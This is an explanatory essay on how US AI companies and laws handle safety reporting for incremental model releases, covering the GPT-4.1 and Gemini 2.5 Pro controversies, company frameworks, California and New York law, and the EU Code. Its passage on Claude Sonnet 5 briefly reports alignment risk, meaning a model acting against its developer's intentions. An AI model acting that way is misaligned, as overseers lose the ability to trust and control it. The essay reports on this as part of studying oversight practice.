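US developers usually publish a system card with a major new model. They are less consistent about incremental releases, meaning new versions that the developer does not present as a new generation. Until 2026, publishing anything about these releases was voluntary. California law now requires a public report for some of them, but each company must judge which changes are big enough to require one.

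### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

The commitments applied only to some models. For the first seven companies, these were models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the September group, they were models more powerful than the company's own best. The first version is unclear about incremental releases. If "current" meant July 2023, the commitments would soon have covered most upgrades. If the frontier moved with each new model, a company could keep upgrading its second-best model without having to publish a report.

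*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators of whether they had kept their commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score for public reporting was 64%. Anthropic scored 100%, Google 86%, and OpenAI and Meta 71% each. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had reported safety evaluations.

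Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, so a company could get full marks and still publish nothing about its smaller releases. Within four months of their cut-off date, OpenAI and Google both released important models without a system card.

### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025 without a safety report, which drew criticism from AI researchers. According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI answered that GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier model" and so did not need the same level of disclosure. McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained this position when the company added the model to ChatGPT in May. He said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting and did not "surpass o3 in intelligence". OpenAI also launched a Safety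 Evaluations Hub, a web page of safety test results that it planned to update alongside major releases.

Heidecke's argument is reasonable but incomplete. If a stronger model is safe enough to release, a weaker one from the same company probably is too, and the Code accepts a version of this reasoning for "similarly safe or safer" models. But GPT-4.1 was also a big improvement on GPT-4o, which people were already using. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports a gain of 21.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. Without a safety report at launch, outsiders had no good way to check whether the improved coding skills had made the model more dangerous.

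Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most advanced model, so it could not make the same argument. It released a preview in March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Google published the card on 16 April. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quote an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

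A longer report followed in late June. That August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* had argued in the spring that Google's pledges clearly covered the model, because Google called it "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks".

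According to the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google publishes one detailed technical report per model family, and the next would come after the 2.5 series was generally available. Under this policy, a company can offer a model to the public as a "preview" for months before publishing the full report. The Code makes this harder, because a Model Report is due when the model goes on the EU market, and calling the release a preview would probably not change that. In their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter named Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of a model it covers.

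Earlier that year, OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks late, and Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one.

### Company policies

When the Code came out, companies' published documents already described many similar measures. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with the safety policies and model cards of more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's safety measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. The paper did not assess legal compliance. A relevant passage may fall well short of what a measure requires, and it doesn't show that the company does the same for every new version.

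#### Anthropic

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, in February 2026. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which each describe the risks of all the company's public models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. It still issues system cards.

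Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis between Risk Reports if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. An earlier system card counts as a public analysis. A series of small upgrades, each with its own card, might never trigger this rule, because each would be compared with the one before it. The regular Risk Reports limit this problem, since they must cover all the models Anthropic has on the market.

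Anthropic can redact the public version of a report for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. It must get an outside review if the redactions are significant and the report covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review.

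Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new policy contains no hard commitments, and that Anthropic both makes the argument for safety and decides whether it is good enough. The second objection is fair, but the first is too strong for Risk Reports, because anyone can check whether Anthropic published one on time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* similarly distinguishes the policy's commitment to publish these reports from its safety goals, which Anthropic itself does not treat as hard commitments. Still, Anthropic can change the schedule with its board's approval. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), it had already revised the rule on separate analyses in May.

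#### OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets both California law and the Code. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its approach to severe risks, including where that approach goes beyond the law. One document can serve both sets of rules because they overlap substantially. The evaluation organisation METR also drew on both sets for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which has a section on updating model reports.

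The section on model reporting follows the Code closely but is looser in a few places:

- **Six-monthly updates:** Where the Code requires an updated report, OpenAI promises only to "determine whether to update" it.
- **Unchanged models:** The Code's exception covers only models that have not changed. OpenAI's covers any model whose capabilities have not *materially* changed, so it could skip an update after a small improvement.
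- **Tests of new versions:** OpenAI says it "may" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model, to decide whether the report needs an update.

These differences may not matter in practice, because the document is a public summary of a fuller Framework that may be stricter. OpenAI also committed to the Code's wording, rather than its own, when it signed. But if OpenAI applies the looser test, the AI Office could receive fewer updates than the Code requires.

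OpenAI may also struggle to use the exception for similarly safe models, because a model must qualify for every identified risk, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Without good tests, OpenAI would find it hard to show that a new version is no more manipulative than the last.

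#### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large US developers also have written policies. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the Code with version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, and xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Such policies change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026.

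### Recent releases

Anthropic's releases in the summer of 2026 show how one company documents models that are not all new generations.

Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June. It described the model as an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 that did not advance the company's capability frontier, because its Opus and Mythos models were stronger. GPT-4.1 was in much the same position, but for Sonnet 5 the company ran risk tests and published the results. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 posed very low alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions), though higher than earlier Sonnet models had. A company that compares a new model only with its strongest one could therefore miss that the new model is riskier than the one it replaces.

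Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July. Its *System Card* (2026) reports new tests and refers to an older assessment, in which Anthropic judged the more capable Claude Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. The Code allows a similar comparison, but a company has to make it separately for each risk.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Two days later, Anthropic revised the models' *System Card* (2026) and added a changelog. Most of the changes corrected small errors, but one dealt with safeguards that had changed since the first version. The Code also requires a changelog when a company updates its Model Report, but the public cannot see that changelog.

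In September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Despite the small change in version number, Anthropic said the model advanced the frontier in coding and problem-solving, and it issued a full *System Card* (2026) on the day of release. The card runs to more than 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic had also published a Risk Report in August.

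Companies may publish only a few lines about smaller changes. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI changed the default system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational, and announced this in its *Model Release Notes*. A change of tone would rarely justify a new safety assessment.

Anthropic's cards show that a company can document frequent releases in detail, but they are not evidence of what its competitors do. No voluntary policy requires those competitors to provide the same detail.

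### US law

#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic supported it, arguing that it would prevent companies from quietly abandoning practices such as publishing system cards.

California's law applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so some models fall under the AI Act's strictest rules but not under the California law.

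A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can publish this information in a system card instead of a separate report.

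California's law leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Companies therefore have a lot of control over which incremental releases require one. OpenAI's framework treats its Model Report as the California transparency report too, but its model reporting section limits the update rules to models under the EU AI Act and does not explain what counts as a substantial modification in California.

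California also has no equivalent of the Code's six-monthly update. If users find a way around a model's safeguards after release, the developer may have to report a serious incident to the state, but it does not have to revise the transparency report.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a large developer breaks its own published framework, so it matters which document contains a promise. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and a separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the schedule for Risk Reports.

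#### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on changes that brought it close to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

No federal law requires system cards. Anthropic has proposed a law that would make companies publish a card with each model and update it if they substantially modify the model.

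### GPT-4.1 under the Code

If OpenAI released GPT-4.1 today, with GPT-4o and o3 already on the market, the Code's requirements would depend on facts that OpenAI has not made public, starting with how much computing power it used to train the model. They would not depend on whether GPT-4.1 was a "frontier model" in OpenAI's sense.

- **Below 10²⁵ operations:** OpenAI would owe nothing under the safety chapter, unless the Commission designated the model as having systemic risk.
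- **Above 10²⁵, with its own pre-training run:** GPT-4.1 would be a new model. OpenAI would need a full risk assessment before release and a Model Report by release, even if o3 were stronger.
- **Above 10²⁵, built by further training GPT-4o:** GPT-4.1 would be a new version of GPT-4o. The jump in coding ability could help with cyberattacks, so OpenAI would probably have to repeat the risk assessment and update the report before release.

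The comparison with o3 could still let OpenAI skip external testing. GPT-4.1 could count as similarly safe if it scored no higher than o3 on the relevant tests and had no other feature that made it riskier. Saying that it "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence" would not be enough to prove this. OpenAI would have to compare the two models risk by risk, including their tools and safeguards, and it has not published such a comparison.

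Similarly safe status would also remove the duty to publish a summary of the Model Report. The AI Office would then have received the evidence that critics asked for in April 2025, but the public might still have received nothing.

California's law might not have applied to GPT-4.1 either. It would apply only if OpenAI had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it and it was a new model or a substantial modification of an old one.

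### Public cards and confidential reports

One advantage of the American approach is that anyone can read a system card. Researchers noticed within days that GPT-4.1 didn't have one. After they criticized the omission, OpenAI promised to publish more test results. If a signatory failed to update a Model Report, probably only the company and the AI Office would know. Public cards also let researchers compare a company's claims with their own tests.

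The Code requires more information from companies, however, such as random output samples and the conditions under which the case for release would fail. It can also require an update long after release, while California's reporting rule applies at release. This difference is important for incremental releases because a model can become riskier through new tools or new uses without any launch.

The table uses Anthropic's Risk Reports as the example of company policy, since they are voluntary and have a fixed schedule.

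| | The Code | Company policy (Anthropic's Risk Reports) | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A new systemic-risk model; anything that materially undermines the acceptance justification; six months passing, for the most capable models | Three to six months passing; a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model | A new or substantially modified frontier model |
| **Deadline** | New models: report by release. Deliberate changes: update finished before release and delivered within five business days of confirmation | Within six months of the last report | Before or at release |
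| **Reader** | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only where necessary | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
| **Required content** | Full test results, output samples, safeguards, reasons for release and failure conditions | Test results, safeguards, overall level of risk, and why the benefits justify it | Basic facts; large developers add summaries of risk assessments and outside testing |
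| **Sanction** | None in the Code itself; AI Act fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None in the policy itself | Up to $1 million per violation |
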